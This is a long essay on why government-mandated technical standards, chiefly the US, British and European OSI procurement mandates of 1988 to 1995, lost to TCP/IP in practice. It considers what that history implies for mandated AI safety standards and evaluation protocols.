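# When Government-Mandated Technical Standards Lose to Industry Practice, and What That Implies for AI Safety Standards

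## Technical standards, mandates and common practice

A technical standard is a written, repeatable specification for a product, test or process. Standards set the width of railway track and the colours of traffic lights. As late as 1927, green meant "go" in some American states and "stop" in others, according to *The ABC's of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies, engineering societies and international committees write most standards. Governments write some too, and sometimes they issue a mandate, which is a legal or administrative order to use a particular standard. Mandates can fail. In a well-known case from the late 1980s, the US and British governments told their agencies to buy computer networks built on one family of standards, but the agencies kept using another, which became the basis of the internet.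 Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now draw lessons from that history, the bleakest being that government safety standards for AI will also lose to industry practice. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the kind of standard, the kind of mandate and what counts as failure.

### Who issues a standard and who follows it

A de jure standard is one that a government or a formal standards body has issued or adopted. A de facto standard is a practice that most of a market follows without being required to. Breitenberg gives the example of IBM's design for the personal computer, which became a de facto standard once the rest of the industry adopted it.

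A standard counts as a "voluntary consensus standard" because of how it was written. The official US definition comes from *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular in which the White House budget office (OMB) tells agencies how to handle standards. The process must be open to anyone with an interest, and no single interest may dominate it. Participants must get notice, time to object, a fair hearing and a way to appeal. The text needs general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. US agencies must prefer these standards to "government-unique" ones, which the private sector generally ignores unless a rule or contract requires them. An agency that departs from this policy must report its reasons.

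These labels depend on who issued a document, how its writers agreed on it and how many people follow it, so all of them can come to apply to one document, as they did to the USB-C specification. An industry group, the USB Implementers Forum, wrote it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a formal international standards body, then adopted it, according to ANSI's *IEC Formally Adopts USB Type-C, USB Power Delivery and USB 3.1 Specifications* (2016). By November 2022, the date of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) on common chargers, the connector was in global use and a European standards body had also adopted it. The directive made the connector compulsory for phones, tablets, cameras and other devices from 28 December 2024 or 28 April 2026, depending on the type of device, according to the European Parliament's *Radio Equipment Directive*, a summary of the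 law.

Boiler standards developed in a similar way much earlier. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private body, first issued its Boiler Code in 1914. By Breitenberg's count, 49 states have since written all or part of this voluntary code into law.

But formal adoption does not guarantee use. In February 1904 a fire destroyed 1,526 buildings in Baltimore. Fire crews came to help from as far away as New York, but many could do nothing because their hose couplings did not fit the city's hydrants. The National Fire Protection Association then adopted a national standard for hydrant connections. Seck and Evans (2004) found that, a hundred years later, only 18 of the 48 most populous US cities had installed hydrants that met it. One likely reason is the installed base, economists' term for the equipment and users already committed to a standard. A city with thousands of working hydrants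 and matching hoses would have to pay now for a change that would benefit it only when neighbouring fire crews came to help.

### Who gains and who is tempted to defect

Hose couplings, phone plugs and network protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) are compatibility standards, which become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them. Economists call this a network effect. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) describes the situation as a coordination game, in which the players do best by cooperating. Suppose two neighbouring towns each gain 2 if their hose couplings match and 0 if they do not. Once both have chosen the same coupling, neither gains by changing it, so the standard needs no enforcement. It is harder to agree on a coupling in the first place, or to replace it later. A town that switches alone drops from 2 to 0, even if the new coupling is better.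 A government that mandates a compatibility standard against an established rival is asking the first users to take that loss.

Safety standards, such as those for boilers and car brakes, limit harm, often to people other than the buyer and seller. When a factory boiler bursts, the neighbours suffer. They gain most from the standard, but the owner pays for the thicker steel and so is tempted to skimp. Cihon compares cases of this kind to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. If two factories share a lake, for example, each might be able to spend 3 on a filter that spares the other 5 in damage. Each loses 3 if both install filters and 5 if neither does, but a factory always saves 3 by not installing its own, whatever the other does. A standard that requires filters therefore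 needs inspectors, penalties or customers who insist on it. Boilers are a harder case, because the neighbours own no boiler and so have nothing to bargain with.

An evaluation protocol specifies how to run a test. The R-value on a roll of home insulation is useful to buyers because US Federal Trade Commission standards tie it to standardised test procedures. For an AI model, the protocol covers the tasks, the tools the model may use, the effort the testers put in, the scoring and the reporting. A common protocol benefits buyers and the producers of good products. Like a plug standard, it becomes more useful as more companies follow it, because readers can compare more results. But as with safety standards, companies may be tempted to depart from it. A company whose product looks better under easier conditions has a reason to ease them, and someone who sees only the score will not notice.

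A test also needs a passing mark before it can limit harm. A standard for water pipes, for example, may set both the pressure a pipe must withstand and a method for checking that it does. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, makes this point about AI. If a standard offers ways to measure risk but sets no threshold beyond which the risk is unacceptable, the public cannot infer from a company's compliance that it has managed the risk acceptably.

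### What a mandate binds

In 1689, after a fire, Boston made it a crime to manufacture bricks in any size other than 9 by 4 by 4 inches. This was in effect a market-access rule, a mandate that a product must meet before anyone may sell or operate it. A procurement mandate governs only what government agencies specify when they buy. If Boston had required that size only for its own buildings, brickmakers could have kept selling other sizes to everyone else. Trade law also separates the two types of mandate. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers compulsory "technical regulations" for products and leaves governments' purchasing specifications to a separate agreement.

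The difference is partly due to leverage. A market-access rule applies to every seller, while a procurement mandate applies only to those who want the government's business, and they can make one version for the government and another for the rest of the market. The force of a procurement mandate therefore depends on how large a customer the government is.

An agency can also be required to buy a technology without being required to use it. An office that must buy printers able to print on both sides of the paper may keep printing on one. Official language can hide this gap, because OMB counts an agency as "using" a standard once the agency has written it into a purchase or a regulation. By that definition, an agency could use a network standard for years without sending a message over it. This possibility is relevant to the US network mandate of the late 1980s, which governed purchases.

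Conformity assessment is any demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets a standard's requirements. It may be a laboratory test, an inspection, a certificate from an outside body or the supplier's own declaration. The UL mark on an electrical appliance, for example, reflects an outside check by Underwriters Laboratories. European rules instead let makers of phones with USB-C sockets assess their own production. USB-IF, the industry group behind the connector, runs a testing programme that gives these makers documents to show the authorities.

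Outside certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their effect on the environment, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet Cihon counts over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017. Companies pay for it partly because it improves their reputation with regulators. Cihon also concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. The certificate attests that a factory has a system for managing its environmental effects, so a certified factory may still pollute.

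### What it means for a mandate to lose

A mandate loses to industry practice when people go on doing, or return to doing, what they would have done without it. This can happen in four ways:

1. *Non-adoption.* The people whom the mandate binds do not take up the standard, whether they ignore the order or obtain exemptions from it. A city told to replace its hydrants keeps the old ones.
2. *Paper compliance.* They meet the requirement in documents while practice stays unchanged. A manager signs the log for a fire drill that nobody held.
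3. *Repeal.* The government withdraws the mandate, or turns it into an option, because practice has gone elsewhere.
4. *Survival without influence.* The mandate stays in force, and people may even obey it to the letter, but it no longer shapes what they do. Builders put a telephone socket in every new flat and the tenants use their mobiles.

Repeal counts as a loss only where industry practice has gone against the mandate. WTO members have agreed not to keep a technical regulation once the circumstances that gave rise to it no longer exist, so a government may instead repeal a rule because it has achieved its purpose. A safety standard can also fail without losing to industry practice, if companies follow it faithfully but people still get hurt because it required the wrong thing.

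The European charger law is a hard case for this definition because it required companies to do what many of them already did. Phone makers had signed a voluntary agreement in 2009, which cut the number of charging solutions from 30 to 3, according to European Sources Online, and USB-C was widely used before the law required it. The mandate has not lost in any of the four senses, but it can't be credited for phones that would have had the connector anyway. It could change only the phones that would otherwise have used something else. The European Union justified the law by the fragmentation that remained after voluntary efforts, and Apple, whose iPhones still had the company's own connector when the directive passed, switched to USB-C the following year.

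A mandate should be judged both by whether it lost and by how far it moved practice from where it was already heading. By the second measure, the charger law probably achieved a modest change by making the last holdouts switch. A law that copied a practice every company already followed could not lose at first, but its only effect would be to make backsliding illegal. That may still be worthwhile where companies are tempted to backslide, which is relevant to AI laws that require developers to follow safety policies they wrote themselves.

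The charger law could also lose to industry practice later, because its connector requirement covers only devices that charge by wire. If phone makers replaced sockets with wireless charging, the requirement would remain in force but no longer affect their phones' design. European lawmakers foresaw this risk, and they empowered the Commission to amend the wired specifications as technology changes and tasked it with promoting common wireless ones.

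### The argument from OSI

The argument that mandated evaluation protocols and safety standards will lose to what AI developers already do rests on a precedent from computer networking. In the late 1980s governments ordered their agencies to buy networks built on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols developed by formal international bodies. The agencies kept using TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet now runs, because TCP/IP already worked. In a mailing-list post, *GOSIP & compliance* (Cole, 2022), the engineer Clem Cole states the general rule: "economics is the high order bit", whether or not anyone has legislated. AI developers, too, already have a working practice. They test their models by their own methods and publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Formal standards arrive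 more slowly; NTIA puts the usual time from first proposal to publication at roughly three years for the main international bodies.

Writers who compare the internet with AI often draw milder lessons. The Communications of the ACM blog post *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* attributes the victory of TCP/IP to its light, practical design and recommends the same for AI. Mueller (2026) argues that private standards govern AI better than traditional regulation does, but grants that they are nonbinding and that industry can capture them. The strong argument needs a further premise, that a safety standard competes with industry practice as a network protocol does. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* offers some support to both sides. The 50 standards experts they interviewed reported that few companies adopt existing international AI standards,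 because the incentives are weak. But Roberts and Ziosi also write that AI "is not like a rail gauge", because outside open-source models, one company's system has little need to connect with another's. If so, network effects would do little to stop developers from adopting a mandated safety standard for AI, or to keep them following it once they had.

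## The US government's OSI mandate, 1988 to 1995

In 1988, a US federal agency often owned several makes of computer that could not exchange data. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the revised text of the American mandate, calls such systems "islands". Both TCP/IP and OSI let network managers join them without depending on a single supplier. *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996) traces TCP/IP's rise to the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, which funded the early work and from January 1983 required TCP/IP on every computer connected to its research networks. By 1988 a manager could buy machines with TCP/IP built in and use them for email, file transfer and remote login (running programs on a distant computer). But TCP/IP had grown out of an American research project and had no formal international standing. OSI had the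 backing of the International Organization for Standardization and the telephone administrations' standards body, and it provided addresses for more machines. However, fewer manufacturers sold it, and several of its parts were unfinished.

Officials expected OSI to become the common network because they expected every large manufacturer to build it. As late as 1991, NIST wrote that OSI products "are or soon will be available from major vendors" and noted that its choices were consistent with specifications industry had drawn up for factory and office networks. The internet's own engineers went along with this, at least in public. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (RFC 1169), described the internet's technical bodies as "fully committed to integrating OSI". Vint Cerf had helped design TCP/IP, and Mills worked at NIST. Their memo gave the official view of the board that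 oversaw the internet's technical development.

### What the mandate required

The committees behind the OSI standards had reached agreement partly by leaving options open. The transport layer, for example, which carries data from one end of a network to the other, had five classes. Two products built on different options might not work together, so an agency could not simply order "OSI". A group of officials from several agencies therefore wrote the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP, which specified a subset of the standards and their options. For traffic between government systems, they chose transport class 4.

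NIST issued the first version in August 1988 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 146. Agencies had two years to prepare. From 15 August 1990, they had to cite its protocols in solicitations and contracts when buying network products that did the same jobs as those protocols. The second version, FIPS 146-1, came out on 3 April 1991 and added more protocols, but agencies did not have to ask for those until after 3 October 1992.

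| Job | TCP/IP protocol | OSI protocol in GOSIP | When agencies had to ask for the OSI protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Simple Mail Transfer Protocol | Message Handling Systems (X.400) | from 15 August 1990 |
| File transfer | File Transfer Protocol | File Transfer, Access and Management (FTAM) | from 15 August 1990 |
| Remote login | TELNET | Virtual Terminal | after 3 October 1992 |

The mandate covered only jobs for which GOSIP had a protocol, so for its first two years an agency that wanted only remote login could buy TCP/IP without mentioning OSI. Directory services, which look up users and machines, were planned for a later version of GOSIP. The 1991 text still relied on the 1984 X.400 standards for email, although the telephone administrations had issued a major revision with new security services in 1988.

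NIST gave the mandate four objectives: to let computers from different manufacturers work together, to save agencies money by giving them more suppliers to choose from, to give government access to advanced technology, and to "stimulate the development of commercial products" that followed OSI. The government was therefore also using its purchases to help create a market for OSI products.

Testing was supposed to give buyers confidence in the new products. Conformance tests check that a product follows the specification, and interoperability tests check that it works with other products in realistic conditions. In April 1991 NIST's testing policy was still only a proposed standard, and it covered only the first version of GOSIP. For the newer protocols, the official in charge of each purchase had to make sellers substantiate their claims and had to specify the interoperability tests, including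 the products, scenarios and criteria for passing. NIST set no performance criteria, so unless the buyer added a speed requirement, a product could meet every part of GOSIP and still be slower than the agency's existing network.

### How an agency could comply and keep TCP/IP

NIST wrote in 1991 that "GOSIP does not mandate that government agencies abandon their favorite computer networking products." Agencies had to buy OSI capabilities "in addition to any other requirements", but "for the indefinite future" they could also buy other protocols, including proprietary ones.

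Suppose, for example, that in the summer of 1991 an agency wants to buy 50 workstations for a new regional office. The staff will need email, file transfer and remote login. Headquarters already runs TCP/IP.

1. The agency decides whether GOSIP applies. This is a new network, so it does, for email and file transfer. Remote login is still exempt. If the agency had merely been adding compatible machines to the network at headquarters, it would have had no duty to convert that network to OSI and could have bought more of the same.
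2. The contracting officer writes the OSI email and file-transfer protocols into the request for proposals. The officer also asks for TCP/IP, because the new office has to exchange files with headquarters.
3. The winning bidder supplies test results for its OSI software, and the officer accepts them before awarding the contract.
4. The workstations arrive with both sets of protocols. The office connects to headquarters over TCP/IP, and the OSI software stays switched off.

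The agency had complied in full once it requested, bought and received OSI, because the standard did not require anyone to send messages over it. Under the White House budget office's later definition, the agency was also "using" OSI.

An agency that did not want to pay for the extra software could seek a waiver, which its head could approve if compliance would harm the agency's mission or impose a large cost that savings elsewhere in government would not offset. But a waiver required a written decision explaining the grounds, a copy to NIST, prompt notice to a committee in each house of Congress, and publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A waiver for a purchase also required a notice in the government's daily bulletin for contractors. An agency with money to spare may well have found it easier to buy the OSI software and leave it unused.

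It was easier for an agency to conclude that the mandate did not apply. Cerf and Mills explained that each agency made this judgment for itself, and that a purchase outside GOSIP's scope needed no waiver. They added that NIST was not responsible for enforcement. Any enforcement would have to come from the agencies' ordinary process for planning and buying networks, so in practice the agencies bound by the rule also policed it.

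Cerf and Mills published their memo in August 1990, the month the mandate took effect, to correct what they called a common misunderstanding that agencies had to move entirely to OSI at once. They blamed the misunderstanding on the trade press, hearsay and the brevity of the standard's wording. NIST co-wrote the memo and eight months later put the same permissive reading into FIPS 146-1. That makes it less likely that the memo was just an attempt to play down the mandate by Cerf, who spoke for internet engineers with a working network to protect.

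There were also good reasons for the permissive wording. Agencies needed to keep their existing networks running while they added OSI, and some TCP/IP or proprietary products had features or speed that GOSIP products lacked. Cerf and Mills concluded that an immediate switch was unrealistic because TCP/IP already had so many users, few OSI products were on sale, and standards for routing, network management and directories were still incomplete. A stricter mandate would have forced agencies to give up services they were using before OSI replacements were available.

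### What the agencies did

The mandate did help bring OSI products to market. NIST's register of products that had passed conformance tests fills about 80 pages in the April edition of its *Validated Products List* (1995), the last before the mandate ended, compared with about 15 in an earlier NIST list. Ten laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Taiwan had registered to run the tests. Officials who wanted to stimulate commercial OSI products could count this as a success.

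However, the page count overstates OSI's strength. The network-equipment maker Cisco registered at least six router models on a single day in August 1993, all with the same software release and all for X.25, a standard for carrying packets of data across a network. Mulvenna and Boland list X.25 among the technologies that could carry TCP/IP traffic as well as OSI traffic, so an agency could have bought one of these GOSIP-tested routers and run only TCP/IP through it. The list also does not record which products agencies bought or which protocols they ran.

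The direct evidence about use is qualitative, but all of it suggests that agencies favored TCP/IP over OSI. NIST's *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility*, which announced a review of the policy in October 1993, reported that many agencies had "dramatically increased their use of the Internet" over the past few years and had invested heavily in TCP/IP systems. It said only that agencies "have made commitments" to implement GOSIP, and it acknowledged that OSI still had fewer commercial products than TCP/IP. Bradner's *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994), a column in the trade paper *Network World*, said that the people who had to get networks working had been "voting with their designs for quite a while". It described the review as a response to the "disconcerting (to some)" fact that the use of other protocols, above all TCP/IP, had continued to expand since 1988.

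Bradner was hardly neutral, since he was a trustee of the Internet Society and helped run the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards. Mulvenna and Boland are more persuasive because they had worked on OSI. Mulvenna had been NIST's contact for GOSIP, and Boland had written its users' guide and chaired the workshop where implementers agreed on OSI's details. By January 1996 they were reporting that government agencies relied on the internet and TELNET for remote login, and that basic internet email had spread more widely than any other messaging technology, standardised or proprietary. They put the internet at about 40,000 networks and 20 million users. These totals cover the whole internet, so they do not measure the share of federal computers running TCP/IP, but they show how much an agency would have cut itself off from by running only OSI.

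Some officials did not believe in the policy. In March 1994, on a mailing list about secure email, a GOSIP supporter complained that a project office had circulated a file in Microsoft Word, missing a chance to show "a serious commitment to GOSIP principles". GOSIP by then included a vendor-neutral document format. Rob (1994) replied on the same list, in *Re*, that a number of people in government were not committed to those principles, and that some of them thought they had good reason. One mailing-list remark is weak evidence of how common this attitude was, but it is consistent with NIST's decision six months earlier to reopen the question.

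It is harder to establish how many agencies bought OSI and left it idle, how many obtained waivers, and how many never asked for OSI. Under the rules, every waiver led to a public notice, but there was no notice when an agency decided for itself that GOSIP did not apply or bought OSI software it never used.

### The panel that reopened the question

NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel in September 1993 at the request of the White House budget office and two councils of officials responsible for federal networks and information systems. According to the abstract of NIST's *Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, the panel's task was to reassess what the government needed from open networks and to recommend a policy on TCP/IP, OSI and, where appropriate, proprietary protocols.

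All nine members came from federal agencies. Diane Fountaine of the Defense Department was the chair. NASA had two seats, and the Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Energy, Commerce, the General Services Administration (which handles much government purchasing) and the National Science Foundation had one each. The National Science Foundation had a stake in the outcome because it had paid for a national TCP/IP backbone that did much to spread the internet. But most members represented agencies that bought networks to support other work.

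The panel met eight times between October and December 1993 and published a draft in January 1994. Milo Medin, one of the two members from NASA, summarised its reasoning in slides for an IETF meeting that March. The panel started from the view that getting the agency's job done was the most important goal. It wanted agencies to have more discretion over how they solved problems, and to be judged on results rather than on whether they had completed a checklist. It also thought government should choose networks as a business would, by weighing costs and benefits, instead of through the "mindless pursuit of standards for standards sake".

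Under GOSIP, an agency complied by specifying certain protocols. The panel instead asked whether the agency's computers could exchange data with the other computers they needed to reach, and by that test TCP/IP was often the better purchase. According to Medin's slides, the panel's report also concluded that nobody was ever likely to deploy a large network based on OSI's counterpart to the Internet Protocol. If so, an agency that followed the spirit of GOSIP was preparing for a network that would probably never be built.

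The panel proposed an order of preference, with open, voluntary, international standards first, national and industry-consortium standards next, and widely used proprietary standards last. Until then OSI could claim formal international standing and TCP/IP could not. The draft, as Bradner quotes it, proposed that IETF standards should now qualify for the top rank "on an equal basis with standards from internationally recognized standards organizations". The panel also wanted a rewritten FIPS 146 to recognise mixtures of the two suites, so that an agency could, for example, use OSI email over a TCP/IP network.

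Medin counted 81 comments on the draft. Those from US organisations were two to one in favour, those from abroad were three to one against, and most standards organisations objected strongly. Medin, who sided with the supporters, said that "real users and real vendors" liked the draft and "special interests" did not. Foreign governments had adopted similar OSI requirements, and Medin expected trade issues to make more work for the panel.

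The comments are a poor measure of opinion. In *Coordinated Response to Draft FIRP Report*, Leiner (1994) encouraged individual members of the Internet Society and the IETF to respond and sought a joint response from the internet's governing bodies. Few federal agencies commented, although the policy was about what they had to buy. They may have felt that the panel already represented them, or that the outcome would have little effect on what they did. Medin, at least, believed that the contest "was in reality over a long time ago".

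The panel's final report appeared in May 1994. *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), NIST's official notice, gives the main finding that no single family of protocols met the full range of the government's needs. The panel advised agencies to choose protocols based on whom they needed to communicate with, their existing equipment, cost, the products available and each protocol's status as a standard. Existing equipment, cost and available products favored TCP/IP in most agencies.

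### The end of the requirement

NIST published its proposed changes in September 1994. They would also make FIPS 179, a companion standard for managing OSI networks, optional. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, urged supporters on an internet mailing list to write in, warning that opponents certainly would.

The Secretary of Commerce approved the revision, and the Federal Register published NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) on 15 May 1995. The new standard removed the requirement that agencies specify GOSIP protocols, four years and nine months after that requirement took effect. It also changed the name from Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile to Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies. It instead recommended that agencies use "open, voluntary standards" when buying networks,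 and Congress soon wrote that preference into law for standards in general. The notice named the IETF as a source of such standards, alongside the two international bodies that had developed OSI.

Smaller edits show how much less ambitious the policy had become. In 1991 its first objective was "to achieve" interconnection between different manufacturers' systems, and in 1995 it was "to promote" it. Guidance on buying products that followed open standards of any origin replaced the aim of stimulating OSI products. The September draft had encouraged agencies to "acquire and use" such products, which would have extended the policy beyond purchasing for the first time, but the final text covered only purchases.

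Agencies could still choose OSI. NIST referred those that wanted it to an updated OSI specification and made the associated testing voluntary. NIST also kept the register of tested products, explaining in July 1995 that the list was a convenience for agencies still interested in OSI. The section on tested products had grown by about four pages since April. Manufacturers had invested in OSI, and some of that work was still coming out after the government stopped requiring agencies to ask for it.

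By the time the mandate was repealed, it had lost to industry practice. It had probably lost sooner at some agencies, if they had been buying OSI software to satisfy the rule while running TCP/IP. TCP/IP's victory was also incomplete. Medin thought the real "enemy" had always been proprietary systems, and in 1996 Mulvenna and Boland found that users were still largely locked into them, a situation "not entirely unpleasing to their vendors". The mandate was meant to connect islands of computers that could not exchange data, and that problem remained after the repeal.

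The government withdrew FIPS 146-2 altogether in 1998. By then it had required nothing of anyone for three years.

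## The British and European OSI mandates

Britain's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency (CCTA), which advised government departments on buying and using information technology, published a British GOSIP in March 1988, five months before the American one. A European Community rule on public purchasing had taken effect that February. OSI had stronger formal backing in Europe than in the United States. Yet by 1992 Britain's universities had switched to TCP/IP, even though their planners had been preparing for OSI for years.

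### The British GOSIP

The CCTA produced its first outline of the profile in 1986, and about 150 volunteers from government departments and the computer trade then worked on it. The agency wanted a purchasing specification that non-experts could use as easily as experts. It described the result in the European Commission's *Formal Description of OSI Standards* (1988), an issue of a newsletter on European research. The profile covered file transfer, email and remote login over Ethernet and Token Ring, which connected machines within a building, and X.25, which telephone companies used to carry data over long distances. The CCTA left security, directories and network management for later. It called this edition version 3.0 to match the numbering of similar specifications from General Motors and Boeing.

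A separate Procurement Handbook summarised what a buyer had to know, so that officials would not need the technical text. It included a form on which buyer, supplier and tester could set the requirements as contract terms. A supplier could test its own product for the early stages of a tender, and an independent laboratory would then test the installed system.

It is unclear how binding GOSIP was. The CCTA called it guidance, and the trade publication Tech Monitor described its standards as "recommended". But according to *From Diversity to Convergence* (Rutter, 2005), a history of British computer networks, any company that wanted to supply systems to the government had to follow the profile. Both descriptions can be right, because once a buyer includes a recommended standard in a tender, sellers have to meet it.

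Some buyers copied all of it. Version 3.1 filled four volumes and added directory services and more elaborate email. Vendors complained that purchasers demanded everything in the specifications, whether they needed it or not. Local government seems to have been the worst offender. A council that only wanted to link the computers in its town hall might, for example, have asked for long-distance X.25 connections too. Stephen Harrison of the CCTA told Tech Monitor that "we almost mis-sold it" and that the agency had given vendors the impression that it was "de-skilling procurement".

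The CCTA responded in 1991 with the fourth and last version, which split the documents into a set for suppliers, with the detailed specifications, and a set for purchasers, with a more realistic account of what was on sale. The 1988 edition had already come with a handbook for buyers, so the bigger change was that the agency now warned non-experts that buying OSI required technical knowledge, although it had set out to write something they could use.

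The complaints show that the British mandate affected what buyers wrote in their tenders, but they are poor evidence that buyers used the protocols they requested. A tender that demands every protocol suggests that the buyer had not thought much about which ones the staff would run.

Version 4 also left a gap between the British and American profiles. The British profile used X.25, which sets up a connection before it sends any data. The American profile relied on a "connectionless" protocol, in which each packet carries its own address and travels separately. The CCTA saw little prospect of fully reconciling the two and advised users to choose whichever suited most of their networks. Both governments had required OSI, which was meant to connect unlike systems, but they had specified different ways of moving packets.

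### The European purchasing rule

From February 1988, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 22 December 1986 on standardization* (87/95/EEC, published 1987) legally required member states to ensure that public orders for information technology referred to European standards, or to international standards accepted in the buyer's country, as the basis for exchanging data between systems. The operative article does not name OSI, but the preamble presents public purchasing as a good way to spread OSI standards. TCP/IP did not qualify because no recognised standards body had adopted it.

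Buyers could use other specifications for orders below 100,000 ECU (the European currency unit of the time), as long as this did not obstruct the standards in larger contracts. Above that threshold, the Decision allowed four grounds for an exception:

- the buyer needed to keep an existing system running, and had a recorded plan for moving to the standards later;
- the project was genuinely innovative;
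- the standard was technically inadequate, or nobody could yet test products against it;
- a careful check of the market showed that the standard would not be cost-effective.

A European ministry that wanted to spend 150,000 ECU on extending its TCP/IP network could justify the purchase on grounds of continuity only if it had a plan to leave TCP/IP eventually. An American agency could keep buying more of the same indefinitely. The ministry also had to record its reasons and show them to any bidder who asked, and a disappointed bidder could complain directly to the European Commission. If the ministry argued instead that the OSI standard was inadequate or too expensive, another member state could try to prove that conforming equipment had worked well elsewhere.

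This rule was stricter than the American one, at least as written. But its enforcement depended on objections from rival bidders and other governments, and the third and fourth exceptions were generous while OSI products remained scarce or expensive. Some buyers had hardly adjusted when it took effect. In June 1988 the European Commission's newsletter reported that Danish research institutions had so far bought networks purely on price, performance and functions, and that Denmark had "little tradition for compulsory purchase".

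In 1988 the CCTA also began work with France and West Germany on a European counterpart to GOSIP, the European Procurement Handbook for Open Systems (EPHOS). The handbook recommended X.25 along with the OSI protocols for email and file transfer. Tech Monitor called it mandatory, because officials who bought something else would have to explain why. The Commission's notice on CORDIS, *European Procurement Handbook for Open Systems (EPHOS)*, calls it guidance. The duty to explain came from the Council's Decision, and the handbook helped officials to meet it.

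EPHOS arrived late. According to CORDIS's *EPHOS '94 Conference*, its public launch was in Brussels on 21 and 22 April 1994. About a month later, the American review panel published its final report, which opposed mandating a single family of protocols.

The Decision stayed in force until the end of 2012. By then it clearly had no influence on the spread of OSI, since TCP/IP had won many years earlier. But it covered information technology standards in general, so it may have continued to affect other purchases.

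### How British universities changed protocol

The best-documented European case is JANET, the network that linked British universities and research laboratories. Rutter reconstructed its history from network newsletters and interviews with the people who ran it.

JANET might have used American protocols from the start. In 1973 a working party proposed a national network compatible with the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. The Computer Board, which paid for university computing, rejected the report as unclear. In its second attempt, in 1975, the working party looked instead to the Post Office, because it ran Britain's telephone lines and was building its own data network. The universities then settled on X.25, which corresponds to the lower layers of OSI. The higher layers did not exist yet, so the Joint Network Team, which set the universities' technical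 policy, worked with the Post Office and the Department of Trade and Industry on temporary protocols for jobs such as file transfer. People called these protocols the Coloured Books, after the documents' covers.

This earlier mandate worked. Manufacturers disliked having the Computer Board dictate protocols, but by the mid-1980s they had supplied hundreds of compatible systems. JANET opened in 1984 with about 50 institutions and had 150 by the end of the decade. Its managers therefore had some reason to think that a central funder could choose a standard and get both universities and suppliers to adopt it.

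They planned to replace the Coloured Books with OSI. In 1984 they expected to wait four years for the new standards and to take perhaps fifteen to complete the move. A detailed transition plan, the White Book, followed in 1987. Nearly 2,000 people asked for copies, and the Computer Board allocated £2 million to carry out the plan.

University computer scientists kept asking for TCP/IP, which came free with the Unix operating system many of their departments used. The Joint Network Team refused because it regarded OSI as technically superior and more truly open, and because it lacked the money to build a TCP/IP service that it might later have to abandon. Government policy also mattered because JANET, though not a Whitehall department, ran on public money. Ian Smith, who managed its operations, told Rutter that "we were expected to conform to the GOSIP requirements".

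The pressure grew as researchers found more things they could not do. Physicists in Glasgow needed to work with colleagues at CERN in Geneva, and a gateway that translated email between JANET and the internet was struggling with the load. The decisive case, according to Bob Day, who managed the later TCP/IP service, was X-Windows. This software used TCP/IP to let scientists run a program on a distant computer and see the results as graphics on a local screen. The Joint Network Team tried to make a version that ran over OSI, but manufacturers would not support it because they saw the British market as small.

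In 1991 the Computer Board agreed to a TCP/IP trial but gave it no money, partly because of the commitment to OSI. The trial, which its organisers named Shoestring, began in March, with people at about fifteen institutions donating time and equipment. The TCP/IP packets travelled inside X.25 packets, so the trial could use the existing network. An advisory group still wanted to discourage internet email on JANET in case it undermined the move to OSI, but the Joint Network Team decided to allow it.

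The official service opened in November 1991, and 30 institutions applied within two weeks. Over the next five months the number of connected computers rose from about 5,800 to more than 16,800. TCP/IP traffic grew from 26 gigabytes in August 1991 to 96 gigabytes in January 1992. This comparison overstates the growth because August is a quiet month in universities, but the other figures also show rapid adoption. Within six months of the launch, 80 percent of universities had switched from X.25 to TCP/IP, and at some point in 1992 internet protocols reached 90 percent of traffic.

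It is less clear exactly when TCP/IP overtook X.25. According to a note in the University of Cambridge's *Progress* (2014), it happened rapidly after the pilot began. But JANET was already carrying about 1.6 gigabytes a day in 1988, or roughly 48 a month. Unless X.25 traffic had since fallen by almost half, it still exceeded the 26 gigabytes that TCP/IP carried in August 1991, and TCP/IP overtook it that autumn at the earliest.

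The planners gave up on OSI later than the users did. After launching the TCP/IP service, the Joint Network Team set up another group to study how universities might migrate from TCP/IP to OSI, but it never carried out the plan. Eventually the team went back to its funders. Mike Wells, the first Director of Networking, recalled the argument that by insisting on X.25 "we are inhibiting their ability to do their jobs". The funders made TCP/IP the official protocol and announced that support for X.25 would end by December 1995.

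The mandate failed because users did not adopt OSI, and the failure was more striking than in the United States. American agencies mostly kept and extended TCP/IP networks they already had, while British universities left a working national network that had been built as a stepping stone to OSI.

### Why Europe was a harder test for TCP/IP

Telephone companies gave OSI much of its strength in Europe. In the late 1970s, national operators in Britain, France and Germany announced plans for public X.25 networks, which helped make the standard respectable. By 1990, a European pilot network based on X.25 linked 18 countries. But Britain is an imperfect example of a state monopoly backing OSI. As Ward recounts in *The Futures Past of the UK's Digital Communications Infrastructure*, the Post Office lost its telephone business to the new British Telecom in 1981, and the government sold that company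 in 1984, after setting up a rival, Mercury. The monopoly had helped steer universities towards X.25 in the 1970s, but it ended before GOSIP appeared.

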